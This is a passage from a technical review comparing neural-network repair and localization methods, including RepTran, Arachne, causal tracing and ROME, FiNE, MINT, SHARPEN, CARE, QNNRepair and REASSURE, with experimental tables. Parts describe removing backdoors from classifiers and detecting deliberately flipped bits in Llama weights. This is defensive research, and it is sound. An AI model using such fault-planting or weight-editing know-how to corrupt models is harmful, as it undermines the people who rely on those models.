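C is the sum of the neuron's absolute covariances with all 3,072 neurons, including itself. The first factor is therefore large if the neuron varies more, or varies more in step with others, on one group of inputs than on the other. RepTran rescales both factors to lie between 0 and 1 before multiplying them. Apart from some further rescaling, a weight's score is then:

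weight score = neuron score × (p × forward impact + (1 - p) × gradient loss)

The setting p is normally 0.5. RepTran selects a fixed number of top-scoring weights, and differential evolution searches for their new values.

The neuron score is a product of two factors, so a neuron needs both to rank highly. In the example network, h1 is 3 on every input, so its covariances are zero and every weight connected to it scores zero. This rules out the h1-to-B weight, which Arachne selects and which can correct the error.

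The covariances may also be unreliable. RepTran estimates C_failing from 14 to 56 images, while thousands of images are available for C_passing. Chance covariances are larger in small samples, and taking absolute values prevents them from cancelling. The two sums can therefore differ even for a neuron that behaves the same on both groups.

### How much the score contributes

Ishimoto and colleagues tested RepTran on a vision transformer with 12 blocks. They trained one version on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, and another on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200. The first was 91.18% accurate and the second 86.34%. For each data set, they took the three worst cases of each of three types of error: confusing one particular label with another, giving a label to images that should not have it, and failing to give a label to images that should have it. This produced 18 fault benchmarks. The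 table shows the average results on images held back from the repair.

| Selection method | Weights selected | Repair rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepTran | 472 | 74.7% | 1.5% |
| Arachne | 11 on average | 17.1% | 0.2% |
| Random | 472 | 8.3% | 0.2% |
| Random | 11 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

RepTran had the highest repair rate on all 18 benchmarks, ranging from 14.4% to 95.2%. But it could change about 43 times as many weights as Arachne, which selects weights from a Pareto front, so the user cannot set how many it selects. The team therefore also tested ArachneW, a version of Arachne that averages forward impact and gradient loss and takes the same number of top-scoring weights as RepTran. RepTran and ArachneW differ mainly in the neuron score.

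The next table combines the repair rate with the share of correct answers that survived, using their harmonic mean. A perfect repair scores 1.

| Weights | RepTran, CIFAR-100 | ArachneW, CIFAR-100 | Random, CIFAR-100 | RepTran, Tiny-ImageNet | ArachneW, Tiny-ImageNet | Random, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.494 | 0.263 | 0.017 | 0.430 | 0.313 | 0.005 |
| 236 | 0.910 | 0.853 | 0.097 | 0.810 | 0.789 | 0.118 |
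| 472 | 0.914 | 0.908 | 0.141 | 0.814 | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| 944 | 0.909 | 0.921 | 0.254 | 0.819 | 0.822 | 0.276 |

With 472 weights, RepTran and ArachneW performed almost equally, so most of RepTran's lead over the original Arachne came from changing more weights. RepTran's repair rate was significantly higher than ArachneW's in only one of the eight matched comparisons, on CIFAR-100 with 11 weights, and its break rate was significantly higher in two. According to the paper's abstract, RepTran has higher repair rates than ArachneW whatever the number of weights, but on CIFAR-100 with 944 weights ArachneW tended to repair more.

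Random selection did far worse at every size. Even 944 random weights scored below 11 weights chosen by RepTran or ArachneW. This is strong evidence that localization helps this kind of search, but it does not favour one set of weights. The lists chosen by RepTran and ArachneW had a median Jaccard coefficient of 0.13, which corresponds to sharing about 23% of their weights if the lists are of equal length.

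Other tests also suggest that the details of the score matter little. Changing p from 0.1 to 0.9 had no significant effect. Using only the mean activation as the neuron score worked about as well as multiplying it by the covariances. Using only the covariances significantly lowered both the repair rate and the break rate on Tiny-ImageNet, but not on CIFAR-100.

Ishimoto and colleagues repaired only the last block. They justify this partly by showing that its neurons have the highest average scores. They did not try repairing another block, so these scores are the only evidence from their experiments that the last block is the right choice.

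### The cost in correct answers

For the most common confusion on CIFAR-100, RepTran corrected 20 of the 21 test images but made about 80 of roughly 9,100 correct answers wrong, based on its break rate of 0.9%. The repair may also have corrected errors outside the targeted group, which these measures do not count. By the same calculation, Arachne corrected 4 images and made about 18 correct answers wrong.

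RepTran's fitness function helps explain this. It averages the scores on correctly classified and misclassified images separately, then multiplies the second average by 10. In this benchmark, the search had 19 misclassified images and roughly 9,100 correctly classified ones. If it used all of them, fixing one error could raise the fitness as much as breaking more than 4,000 correct answers would lower it. With a multiplier of 1, the ratio would still be several hundred to one, which may be why values from 1 to 10 made no significant difference.

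The team also applied three versions of PRoViT to the same two matrices, in which PRoViT can change any weight. The table gives the average difference from RepTran.

| Version of PRoViT | Repair rate | Break rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | +1% | +22% | +90% |
| Fine-tuning | +10% | +20% | -84% |
| Fine-tuning, then linear program | +5% | -20% | +51% |

Ishimoto and colleagues emphasize that no version beats RepTran on all three measures. The combined version repaired slightly more and broke fewer correct answers, but took longer. RepTran needed 476 seconds on average, and many users would therefore accept the delay. The linear program alone found no solution within 30 minutes on five of the nine Tiny-ImageNet benchmarks.

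Another count in the paper favours RepTran over PRoViT. For 525 images, the combined version of PRoViT was the only method that broke them in all five runs, compared with 137 images for RepTran and 81 for ArachneW. This count leaves out images that a method breaks in only some runs, so it may understate the damage from differential evolution, which draws its candidates at random and may vary more between runs.

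### Causal tracing

Research on language models has asked a similar question about facts: if a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", which part of the model supplies the answer? Causal tracing tries to find out with three runs:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the internal vectors at every token and layer.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens for "The Space Needle". In one example, the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.923 to 0.001.
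3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved vector at one token and layer. In practice, researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers together.

The tracing effect is the resulting gain:

tracing effect = probability with the saved vector restored - probability without it

This intervention is like CARE's, except that the forced value comes from a run on a real prompt. A large effect means that the restored vector carries information about the answer.

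Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing and an editing method, ROME, in 2022. They found large average effects in the feed-forward parts of early-to-middle layers, at the last token of the subject, and chose to edit there. ROME treats the second feed-forward matrix as a memory. The activations entering the matrix are a key that identifies the subject, and the output is the value stored for it. The edit changes the matrix so that the same key produces a new value.

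In the example network, the failing input's key is (3, 1) and B's score is 2.3. The smallest change, by sum of squares, that raises the score to 2.9 adds 0.18 to the h1-to-B weight and 0.06 to the h2-to-B weight, in proportion to the key. ROME also uses statistics about other subjects' keys to limit side effects. Localization selects only the layer, and the edit can change every weight in the matrix.

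### Does tracing find the best layer to edit?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether edits work better in layers with a larger tracing effect (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023). They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, completed correctly. For each fact, they edited different layers to make the model give a false answer and measured how much of the possible increase in that answer's probability each edit achieved. The correlation between this score and the tracing effect was close to zero at most layers and slightly negative (-0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default.

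The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. There was little variation for tracing to explain, though, because ROME's average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last.

A wider set of experiments, which combined five editing tasks with four editing methods, supports the result better. The tasks included erasing a fact and strengthening one the model already knew. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, much less than in the ROME test, but adding the tracing results still explained at most 3.2 percentage points more.

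The exception was a task that imitates tracing, in which the edit must make the model give the true answer to a prompt with a noisy subject. When the team edited by fine-tuning on this task, tracing explained about 3% more of the variation, compared with 1.5% in the other experiments. The improvement was statistically significant but small, and it was still better to ignore the tracing result for the individual fact and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

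Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, although only some do. Since each block adds to a running total, an edit in one layer may override information that others contribute. They do not conclude that tracing is useless, since it helped show that the last token of the subject is a good place to edit and may correctly show where information travels. But showing where information travels is different from showing where a change would work best, much as a weight can have leverage over an error without being its origin. They caution that their experiments cover short factual prompts and models no larger than GPT-J.

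### Tracing in newer models

Later studies give tracing a limited role. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) examined models that fill in hidden tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Tracing pointed to the same general region as in ordinary language models, and edits there worked well. But the best layers for editing only partly overlapped with those tracing identified, so Park and Jo chose layers by directly measuring how well edits worked.

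Tracing can also point to different layers for the same fact when the wording changes. In one test in *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing located the Space Needle's connection with Seattle at layer 18 for "is located in downtown" and at layer 14 for "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". Three sentences linking the Eiffel Tower with Paris led to layers 12, 16 and 20. These are only a few examples, but they show why a single trace is a weak basis for choosing a layer.

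Some evidence from models that process images or sound favours tracing. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares ways of choosing which layers to edit in Gemma3. Editing the last three layers succeeded 94.77% of the time, editing layers chosen by tracing 95.22%, and editing layers chosen separately for each input 96.00%. The differences were larger on a finer-grained test of generalization, where the three methods scored 70.90, 75.01 and 76.25.

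*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that layers and word positions with larger tracing effects also gave better edits. For the part of the model that processes sound, however, tracing from the first and the last word of the subject led to the same layers, but the first word gave better results. This supports using tracing to choose a position more than to choose a layer, which fits what Hase and colleagues found.

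### A strong edit can hide a poor location

A successful edit may also provide little evidence about the location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied edits that make a language model answer more truthfully. The model had 1,024 attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of a block, and they used probes to identify the 16 whose activations best distinguished true from false answers.

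Researchers first tested a simple edit that shifts each head's output in the direction separating true answers from false ones. With this edit, the 16 selected heads did much better than random sets of 16. But when the researchers used training to find the best possible edit for each set, the random heads did about as well as the selected ones, and both came close to fine-tuning without any restriction to particular heads. They also tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Editing a single head was enough for five of them, although none of the five had a high probe score.

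The difference from RepTran's results, where random selection failed, may come from how much freedom each edit has. Training an edit to a single head in this experiment uses gradients to set 4,224 numbers. RepTran's search adjusts 472 individual weights by trial, and when those weights are selected at random, many of them may hardly affect the answer. Localization is likely to matter more when the repair step is weak or tightly restricted.

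### Selecting neurons in language models

Editing methods can also select individual neurons across many layers. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) introduces FiNE, which scores each feed-forward neuron by multiplying its activation by how strongly its outgoing weights promote the current answer. This score resembles forward impact. FiNE selects the highest-scoring neurons for each token of the answer, then trains their outgoing weights. It changes about 10,000 weights, compared with tens of millions for ROME.

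The experimenters kept the editing step the same but applied it to random neurons instead of the selected ones. "Other names" in the table is accuracy when a prompt refers to the subject by an alias or synonym. "Other facts" is the share of other facts about the subject that the edit left unchanged.

| Model and selection | Edit success | Other names | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, FiNE | 99.8% | 90.6% | 84.2% |
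| GPT-J, random | 85.6% | 60.8% | 85.0% |
| LLaMA-2, FiNE | 99.9% | 89.8% | 92.6% |
| LLaMA-2, random | 98.9% | 73.9% | 89.4% |
| LLaMA-3, FiNE | 100% | 89.6% | 90.5% |
| LLaMA-3, random | 100% | 79.0% | 84.1% |

On the two LLaMA models, editing random neurons was nearly always enough to change the answer to the original prompt. Selecting the neurons helped mainly when the prompt used another name for the subject, so a test that checks only the original prompt would miss most of the benefit. Removing localization from ROME had less effect. Edit success fell by two to three points, and the edited models kept more of the other facts about the subject but wrote more repetitive text.

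A poor selection can be worse than a random one. In the version submitted for review, *Precise Localization of Memories* reports applying FiNE's editing step to neurons chosen by Knowledge Neurons, an earlier gradient-based method. Edit success on GPT-J was 66.6%, compared with 85.6% for random neurons. The two selections may have differed in size, which could account for some of the gap.

FiNE mostly selected neurons in later layers than the ones ROME edits. When FiNE was restricted to a single layer of LLaMA-2, edits succeeded at least 99% of the time in each of the five layers tested. Accuracy on other names ranged from 73.7% at layer 5 to 87.3% at layer 20, and reached 89.8% with no restriction. FiNE excludes the last few layers because editing them made the model's text much more repetitive.

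Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Patching*, repair language models that write computer code. If the model's most likely next token is wrong, their method, MINT, proceeds as follows:

1. Score the feed-forward neurons by combining activations and gradients, to find those that contribute most to the wrong token.
2. Calculate a direction that leads from the wrong token towards the right one.
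3. Simulate a patch to each candidate neuron and measure how much it would help.
4. Patch the most helpful neurons one at a time until the right token ranks first or the number of patches reaches a limit.

A patch mixes the neuron's outgoing weights with the chosen direction:

new weights = (old weights + α × direction) / (1 + α)

In the example network, the direction from A towards B is (-0.71, 0.71). With α at 0.2, h2's outgoing weights change from 2.5 and 0.2 to 1.97 and 0.28, which corrects the failing input and keeps both passing inputs correct. Patching h1 with α at 0.3 also works, even though h1 pushes the output towards the correct label. Gu and colleagues also distinguish neurons that cause a failure from neurons that can solve it, and MINT patches the neurons that can solve it.

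MINT usually needed to change only one or two neurons. On three coding tasks, it produced exactly the right output more often than the best earlier methods, by 5.7% to 20.8% on StarCoder2-3B and by 3.9% to 18.5% on CodeLlama-7B. These comparisons test the whole method, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from the choice of neurons.

### Finding a planted fault

None of these studies can check whether the selected neurons caused the error, but researchers can check this in models where faults have been planted. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) describes a collection of 5,556 labelled transformers, including models with faults that the researchers inserted into known components. The paper's diagnostic tool needs measurements taken during training, so it does not help with a finished model without them.

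Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025), in *BitFlipScope*, plant faults in finished language models by flipping a single bit in one stored weight. Failing hardware or a deliberate attack can cause the same kind of damage. To find the affected block without a clean copy of the model, BitFlipScope multiplies what one block adds to the running total by a factor α:

block's output = block's input + α × block's contribution

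For each block, BitFlipScope tries eight values of α between 0.6 and 1.4 and adds up the absolute changes in the loss. These changes are small for a healthy block, but for a corrupted one the loss rises sharply when α is above 1 and falls when α is below 1. BitFlipScope flags blocks whose totals are far above the median across all blocks.

Karamat and colleagues planted faults in one block at a time, testing four blocks in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and four in one with 8 billion. BitFlipScope found the correct block in all eight cases. In two tests that each had two corrupted blocks, it found both, and it flagged nothing in an undamaged model.

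If a clean copy of the model is available, BitFlipScope compares the two models' internal vectors to find the first block where they differ. It then narrows the search to a layer, a matrix and finally the altered bit. This method also located all the planted faults in the tests.

These faults are easier to find than ordinary errors. The team chose bits whose corruption would do severe damage, much as Arachne's planted-fault experiment favoured weights with a large effect. Corrupting them cut the smaller model's accuracy on a test of general knowledge from 61% to 3.2%. An ordinary error, such as mistaking a cat for a dog, may involve many blocks, none of which behaves unusually overall.

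Knowing the location made a simple repair possible. Without a clean copy, the team set the faulty block's contribution to zero, which raised the smaller model's accuracy to 51% and the larger one's from 3.9% to 56%. The larger model had scored 69% before the fault. Accuracy did not fully recover because zeroing the block also removes its useful computation. When a clean copy was available, replacing the corrupted matrix restored the original accuracy in every case.

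## Does choosing the right weights make the repair succeed?

RepTran's search failed with random weights, but a strong enough edit to random attention heads worked as well as one to selected heads. To find out whether localization itself makes repairs succeed, an experimenter has to change only the selection rule and keep everything else the same, including the search program or solver, the layer and the number of weights. The baseline should be a random selection, drawn many times because a single draw may be lucky or unlucky.

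How often a random choice succeeds depends on which weights it can pick. In the example network, changing any one of the four last-layer weights can correct the failing input and keep both passing inputs correct, so a random choice always works and no ranking can do better. Now suppose the middle layer had 98 more neurons, all of them off on the failing input. The last layer would have 200 weights, and 196 of them would have no effect on that input, so a randomly chosen weight would allow a repair only 2% of the time. A rule that only skipped inactive neurons would succeed every time, even without ranking the four remaining weights.

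### Arachne against random weights

In the 2019 study, Sohn and colleagues made 30 repair attempts per data set, each aimed at one misclassified image. An attempt succeeded if it corrected that image without breaking any of 200 correctly classified ones. The full method succeeded in 20% of attempts on the clothing images, 37% on CIFAR-10 and 63% on the traffic signs. Selecting weights by gradient loss alone succeeded in 20% of attempts on CIFAR-10 and 27% on the traffic signs, and selecting them at random never succeeded.

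The random baseline's zero is weak evidence that choosing the right weights matters, because the baseline could change only one weight, whereas the full method could change every weight on its Pareto front. Each last-layer weight also affects only one label's score. Correcting an image requires raising the correct label's score or lowering that of the highest-scoring label, so only weights feeding those two labels can help. The traffic-sign network has 43 labels, so at most 2 in 43 random choices, about 5%, could have worked. For the other two data sets, which have ten labels each, the limit is 20%. Inactive neurons lower these limits further, because changing the weights leading out of them has no effect.

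Choosing weights by gradient loss alone gave the highest mean accuracy on test images for all three networks. On the clothing images it reached 83.94%, compared with 83.79% for the full method, but on the other two data sets the difference was about one image. Sohn and colleagues explain that gradient loss picks the weights that reduce the overall loss most, while the full method favours weights that directly influence the failing image and may disrupt other answers. The gradient-only version may also have done less harm because it changed only one weight and often failed to repair anything.

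The revised version gave the random baseline about as many weights as the full method selected. Each run targeted a random tenth of the network's errors.

| Data set | Random weights | Errors repaired, full method | Errors repaired, random | Net change in correct answers, full method | Net change in correct answers, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 10.8% | 1.7% | -14.4 | +9.1 |
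| Clothing images | 8 | 8.7% | 5.4% | -17.2 | -6.2 |
| Traffic signs | 14 | 13.0% | 0.9% | +7.5 | +4.8 |

The full method repaired 14 times as many of the targeted errors as random selection on the traffic signs, but only 1.6 times as many on the clothing images, or about nine errors instead of six. On two of the three data sets, random selection left the network with more correct answers overall. The random weights mostly had too little influence to do either good or harm. On CIFAR-10, for instance, they broke 0.1% of the correct answers, while the full method broke 3.1%. (The text of the revised study gives 0.31%, but only the table's 3.1% fits the net change.)

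The comparison also doesn't control for which layer the weights come from. In the clothing classifier, 78,400 of the 79,400 weights lead into the middle layer. If the eight random weights were drawn from the whole network, about 90% of draws would include none from the last layer. Some of the full method's advantage could therefore come from choosing a better layer rather than better weights within it.

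### Most suspicious, least suspicious and random neurons

Sun, Chen and colleagues ran SHARPEN's search on three equal-sized sets of neurons: those with the highest scores, those with the lowest, and a random set. Their tests covered a backdoor and adversarial images on a VGG13 network, and racial unfairness on the Census network.

| Defect | Reduction, random | Reduction, lowest scores | Reduction, highest scores | Accuracy lost, random | Accuracy lost, lowest scores | Accuracy lost, highest scores |
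|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 0.51% | 0.05% | 99.12% | 1.53% | 0.14% | 0.60% |
| Adversarial images | 0.48% | 0.66% | 95.00% | 0.66% | 0.06% | 0.66% |
| Unfairness | 36.36% | 16.67% | 90.80% | 1.54% | 3.05% | 2.37% |

The backdoor initially worked on 97.25% of images. Changing the highest-scoring neurons brought this below 1%, while changing random ones left it near 97%. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the paper gives only one result per selection and no range.

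Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that the lowest-scoring neurons matter more to the network's normal performance than to the defect. The unfairness test fits that explanation, but in the two image tests, changing those neurons barely affected accuracy either, so they may have had little influence on the network's behavior at all.

Two sets with the same number of neurons can also contain different numbers of weights. In a standard VGG13, a filter in the first layer has 27 weights, while one in the last convolutional layers has 4,608. If the random neurons came from the whole network, the search may have had far fewer weights to adjust than with the localized neurons, and in layers further from the output.

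The same paper treats SHARPEN's continued success after switching from CMA-ES to RACOS as evidence that its repairs are largely due to accurate localization. But to support this claim, the experiment would also have to show that RACOS fails when the neurons are chosen at random.

### Unfairness responds to many selections

Random neurons did much better against unfairness than against the backdoor, and the CARE experiments show the same pattern. When Sun and colleagues replaced CARE's selection with the same number of random neurons, the search removed only 6.4% of the backdoors' success on average, compared with 99.5% for CARE's neurons. But across six fairness tasks, based on their table, random neurons removed an average of 73.7% of the unfairness, compared with 61.9% for CARE's, and did better in four of the six.

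Changing random neurons also reduced unfairness, but it lowered accuracy by 11.8 percentage points on average, compared with 1.5 points for the neurons CARE selected. Selecting neurons by gradient gave a similar result, removing 73.6% of the unfairness but lowering accuracy by 17.8 points.

One likely reason is that a network can become fair by becoming less informative. If it gave everyone the same answer, its unfairness would be zero, and with only two labels it may still be right most of the time if one is much more common. A constant answer would also disable a backdoor, as long as it wasn't the attacker's label, but a classifier with ten equally common labels would be wrong 90% of the time. A search that has to preserve accuracy can therefore move closer to a constant answer in the fairness tasks.

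Network size may also matter. CARE's Census network has 139 neurons, so a random tenth of them can considerably influence the output. Its image classifiers have between 31,610 and 107,595 neurons. Random selection is a weaker baseline in a large network, where more neurons are likely to be irrelevant to a particular defect.

### QNNRepair's seven scores

Song and colleagues compared seven suspiciousness formulas with random selection as ways to choose which neurons to repair in quantized networks. They repaired 100 neurons in each case, except in Conv3, a small network with three convolutional layers, where they repaired 30 of the 64 neurons in one layer. The table shows accuracy before and after repair.

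| Network and layer | Repair images | Before repair | Seven formulas | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, last | 1,000 | 65.86% | 69.72–70.70% | 69.56% |
| MobileNetV2, last | 500 | 65.86% | 68.99–69.46% | 69.00% |
| MobileNetV2, last | 100 | 65.86% | 69.42–69.98% | 70.12% |
| MobileNetV2, last | 10 | 65.86% | 70.12–70.73% | 70.18% |
| VGGNet, third from last | 1,000 | 78.57% | 78.64–78.66% | 78.22% |
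| VGGNet, second from last | 1,000 | 78.57% | 78.83% | 78.38% |
| Conv3, second from last | 1,000 | 66.20% | 59.27–59.50% | 32.42% |

On MobileNetV2, random selection achieved most of the improvement. It beat all seven formulas with 100 repair images and five of the seven with ten. This may be because the solver can copy something useful from the full-precision network for any neuron that quantization has disturbed, even one that ranks low.

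The benefit is small but more meaningful for VGGNet. Changing the ranked neurons improved the network slightly, while changing random ones made it worse than before.

The 27-point gap on Conv3 is weaker evidence for localization than it looks, because both repairs damaged the network and ranking the neurons only limited the harm. With only five neurons in the same layer, the ranked selection reached 66.36%, just above the unrepaired network, and the random selection reached 64.74%.

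Song and colleagues also varied the number of neurons and the layer in their four CIFAR-10 networks. Selecting neurons by ranking gave better results than selecting them at random in all 23 comparisons, but apart from that one layer of Conv3, the differences ranged from 0.01 to 1.29 percentage points. The study also compared the best result from the seven formulas with the average of ten random selections. This somewhat favours ranking, because a user would have to choose a formula before seeing the results.

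### Methods that do not select neurons

SHARPEN's backdoor experiments include APRNN, a solver-based method by Tao and colleagues that preserves the network's architecture. APRNN has no step for locating neurons, but someone still has to choose which part of the network the solver may edit. The comparison uses SHARPEN's combined score, which rises when the attack succeeds less often and falls when the network loses accuracy.

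| Network | APRNN, average score | SHARPEN, average score |
|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 93.15 | 97.77 |
| VGG16 | 83.13 | 86.61 |
| ResNet18 | 77.82 | 104.60 |

Each average covers three attacks. APRNN won one of them on VGG13, scoring 98.24 against 97.30 when the trigger was a watermark blended into the image. On VGG16, it came close to SHARPEN without selecting neurons. On ResNet18, it reduced each attack's success by more than 98%, but its average was low because accuracy fell by 31.6% and 28.2% in two of the three cases.

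The combined score can also make very different repairs look alike. For a VGG16 backdoor triggered by a block of pixels, SHARPEN scored 88.54 and APRNN 88.11. SHARPEN reduced the attack's success by 99.84% but lost 11.3% of the network's accuracy, which had been 90.67%. APRNN reduced the attack's success by 88.23% and lost 0.12% of the accuracy. According to the introduction to SHARPEN's paper, its accuracy loss is typically below 2%. The loss was below 2% in seven of the nine backdoor cases, and the paper's discussion of the results includes the caveat that some losses are higher.

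A long localization step does not guarantee a successful repair. CARE took longest to locate neurons on VGG16, but it reduced the attacks' success there by at most 1.75%, compared with at least 83% on the two networks that take smaller images. CARE, APRNN and SHARPEN also change the weights in different ways, so the effect of localization cannot be isolated from these results.

At least one value in this comparison must be wrong. It lists a 19.86% gain in ResNet18's accuracy for INNER, but the network started at 86.89%, so its accuracy after repair would exceed 100%. The paper's headline lead of 10.56 points over INNER depends on the 19.86% figure.

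### Finding the cause or finding leverage

A method that beats random selection may have found the weights that caused the error, or it may only have found weights that influence the output enough to correct it. In the enlarged example network, skipping the inactive neurons raises the success rate from 2% to 100% but doesn't identify the cause of the error. Most random selections from a large network also contain many weights with little influence on the error, so a method can beat them by finding influential weights, whether or not those weights caused the error.

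Results from transformers suggest that much of the benefit of choosing which weights to change comes from how strongly those weights affect the output. Ishimoto and colleagues compared two selection rules that chose largely different weights but led to about equally good repairs. Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing was a poor guide to where an edit would succeed.

A control can also fail because the edit suits the selected components better. Wang and Veitch raise this concern about attention heads. The probes that selected the heads used the same activations as the simple edit. If a head's activations did not separate true answers from false ones, the head received a low probe score, and its estimated edit direction was probably unreliable too. Random heads could therefore do worse because they received poor edits, even if a better edit would have worked.

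With trained edits, the selected heads kept only a slight advantage, and only on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers. The heads may still have a special connection to those probabilities, but editing them was no better for changing what the model wrote.

### Tests that could separate the two

With **planted faults**, researchers know which weights caused the failure. BitFlipScope repaired such faults, but only unusually severe ones, and Arachne used them to test the ranking but not the repairs. A more informative experiment would test both by altering a weight, running the same repair search on that weight and on others with equal leverage, and comparing the results on many unseen inputs. Researchers would also need to plant faults in weights with small gradients, so that responsibility and leverage did not always coincide.

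The example shows why such a test would need many inputs. Suppose the network was correct until somebody raised the h2-to-A weight from 1.9 to 2.5. The original network answers B when h2/h1 is below 0.353, while the altered network answers B only below 0.261. Restoring the altered weight brings back the original boundary exactly. Raising the unaltered h1-to-B weight from 0.7 to 0.9 instead moves the boundary to 0.348. The two repairs disagree only on inputs where h2/h1 is between 0.348 and 0.353, so a small test set would probably miss the difference.

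Researchers can compare the selected weights or neurons with equally influential controls without knowing what caused the fault. For Arachne, the controls could be random weights from the same layer with similar gradient losses and forward impacts. If the selected weights still did better, their influence as measured by those scores could not fully explain the result. For SHARPEN, a useful control would be neurons with large attributions in the faulty network, chosen without using the clean copy. If SHARPEN's neurons did better than these, that would show that information about what the attack changed helps the repair. None of the ablations of Arachne, SHARPEN, CARE or QNNRepair includes a random control matched for influence.

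**Exhaustive comparison** means repairing the network with every possible selection of weights and seeing where the method's choice ranks. Pasichnyk did this for combinations of layer groups. This is impossible for sets of individual weights, since there are about 4 × 10³⁴ ways to choose eight weights from Arachne's clothing classifier. But researchers could test each of the 1,000 weights in its last layer separately to see how many can correct a given error.

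In Wang and Veitch's single-head experiment, five of the 24 sampled heads were each enough on their own. At that rate, about 210 of all 1,024 heads would be enough, though with such a small sample the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 430.

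## Do localized edits do less damage than global ones?

A localized edit can change only selected weights, while a global edit can change any of them. A smaller change to a network's weights does not necessarily disturb less of its behaviour, as the two fixes for the example network show. Raising the h1-to-B weight by 0.2 is the smaller edit, but it changes B's score wherever x1 + x2 is positive. Lowering the h2-to-A weight by 0.6 changes A's score only where x1 exceeds x2. The table compares the two edits over all inputs with x1 and x2 between 0 and 3.

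| | Raise h1 to B by 0.2 | Lower h2 to A by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs with a changed score | All | Half |
| Average change in the score | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Largest change in the score | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Inputs with a changed label | 5.1% | 5.4% |

Raising B's score is the smaller edit, but it affects more inputs and has the larger average effect. Lowering the h2-to-A weight causes the largest single change. Both edits change about the same number of labels, in almost the same places, because a network with two labels chooses between them based only on the gap between their scores. With a third label, C, the edits would differ more. Raising B's score could make B overtake C on inputs where x1 is below x2, whereas lowering the h2-to-A weight would change nothing there.

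### Small changes to the weights, large changes in behaviour

Fu and Li (2021) argue in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* that restricting a repair to a few weights or a single layer, usually to make the calculation easier, limits how much the network's structure changes. It doesn't limit how much the outputs change, since even one weight can affect the output for every input.

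Fu and Li's most striking evidence concerns watermarks, which are images that a network's owner has trained it to label in a particular way. Goldberger and colleagues had already made a digit classifier give these images different labels by finding the smallest change to its last layer that would do so. When Fu and Li tested the repaired networks on ordinary digits, accuracy had fallen from 96.8% to 87.5% after one watermark was removed, 57.1% after five and 6.7% after 25, which is below the roughly 10% expected from guessing.

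An edit can change the weights as little as possible and still destroy the network's normal behaviour. WARP solves for the smallest change to one layer that meets a set of constraints. When those constraints left out the texts the network already handled correctly, the repaired network lost nearly all its general accuracy.

### Confining a repair to part of the input space

Fu and Li's own method, REASSURE, leaves the existing weights alone and adds a patch network whose output is zero on most inputs. It works on ReLU networks, in four steps:

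1. Find the linear region that contains the failing input.
2. Solve a linear program for the smallest correction to the outputs, p, that satisfies the specification throughout the region.
3. Build a support network, whose output g is 1 inside the region and falls quickly to 0 outside it.
4. Combine the two and add the result to the original network's output.

The combination uses this formula, where K is the largest size that p can reach:

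patch = ReLU(p + K × g - K) - ReLU(-p + K × g - K)

Inside the region g is 1, so the patch equals p. Where g is 0, both terms are zero and the original output remains.

The first step causes a problem in the example network, because the linear region around (2, 1) is the whole area where x1 exceeds x2, which also contains the passing input (3, 0). A patch that changed the answer to B throughout the region would make the network wrong on (3, 0). Larger networks usually have much smaller linear regions, so such conflicts should be rarer in them.

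The same formulas work for a smaller flat-sided area inside a linear region, such as the box from the earlier specification, with x1 between 1.9 and 2.1 and x2 between 0.9 and 1.1. A leads by up to 0.96 in this box, so raising B's score by 0.5 and lowering A's by 0.5 gives B the lead everywhere in it. If the support network falls to zero over a distance of 0.1, the patch is at half strength at a distance of 0.05 from the box and has no effect beyond 0.1. The scores for (1, 2) and (3, 0) stay the same, which neither weight edit achieves. But the patch adds 13 ReLU neurons to a network that has two.

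Fu and Li prove that REASSURE always finds a patch and that the patch corrects the whole chosen region. The patch does not change outputs in linear regions that don't touch the chosen one. If its effect falls off steeply enough outside the chosen region, neighbouring regions that already satisfied the specification still do after the repair.

In one experiment, Fu and Li repaired HCAS, a simplified version of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system, which violated a safety rule in 87 linear regions. Their method, REASSURE, and Sotoudeh and Thakur's PRDNN both corrected all 87, but accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.8% with REASSURE and to 85.6% with PRDNN. PRDNN was applied to the first hidden layer. Fu and Li report that applying it to the last layer did worse, but a layer in between might have done better.

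REASSURE added about 66 parameters per region, so patching all 87 regions would add about 5,700 parameters to a network that had around 3,000. A method that confines its changes to small regions needs a new patch for each region, so the network grows with every repair.

Confining the change also limits how far a repair can generalize. Fu and Li repaired an MNIST classifier with 98.0% test accuracy, using misclassified images from the test set, and measured accuracy on the same set. Repairing 10, 20, 50 and 100 images raised accuracy to 98.1%, 98.2%, 98.5% and 99.0%. The test set has 10,000 images, so the repaired images alone account for these gains, and the patches corrected few if any other errors.

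The comparison with other methods includes two kinds of global edit, retraining and fine-tuning. Retraining used the original training data as well as the failing inputs, and fine-tuning did not. The table shows the accuracy after repair.

| Network and failing inputs | Before repair | REASSURE | PRDNN | Retraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 images | 98.0% | 99.0% | 96.1% | 99.0% | 81.9% |
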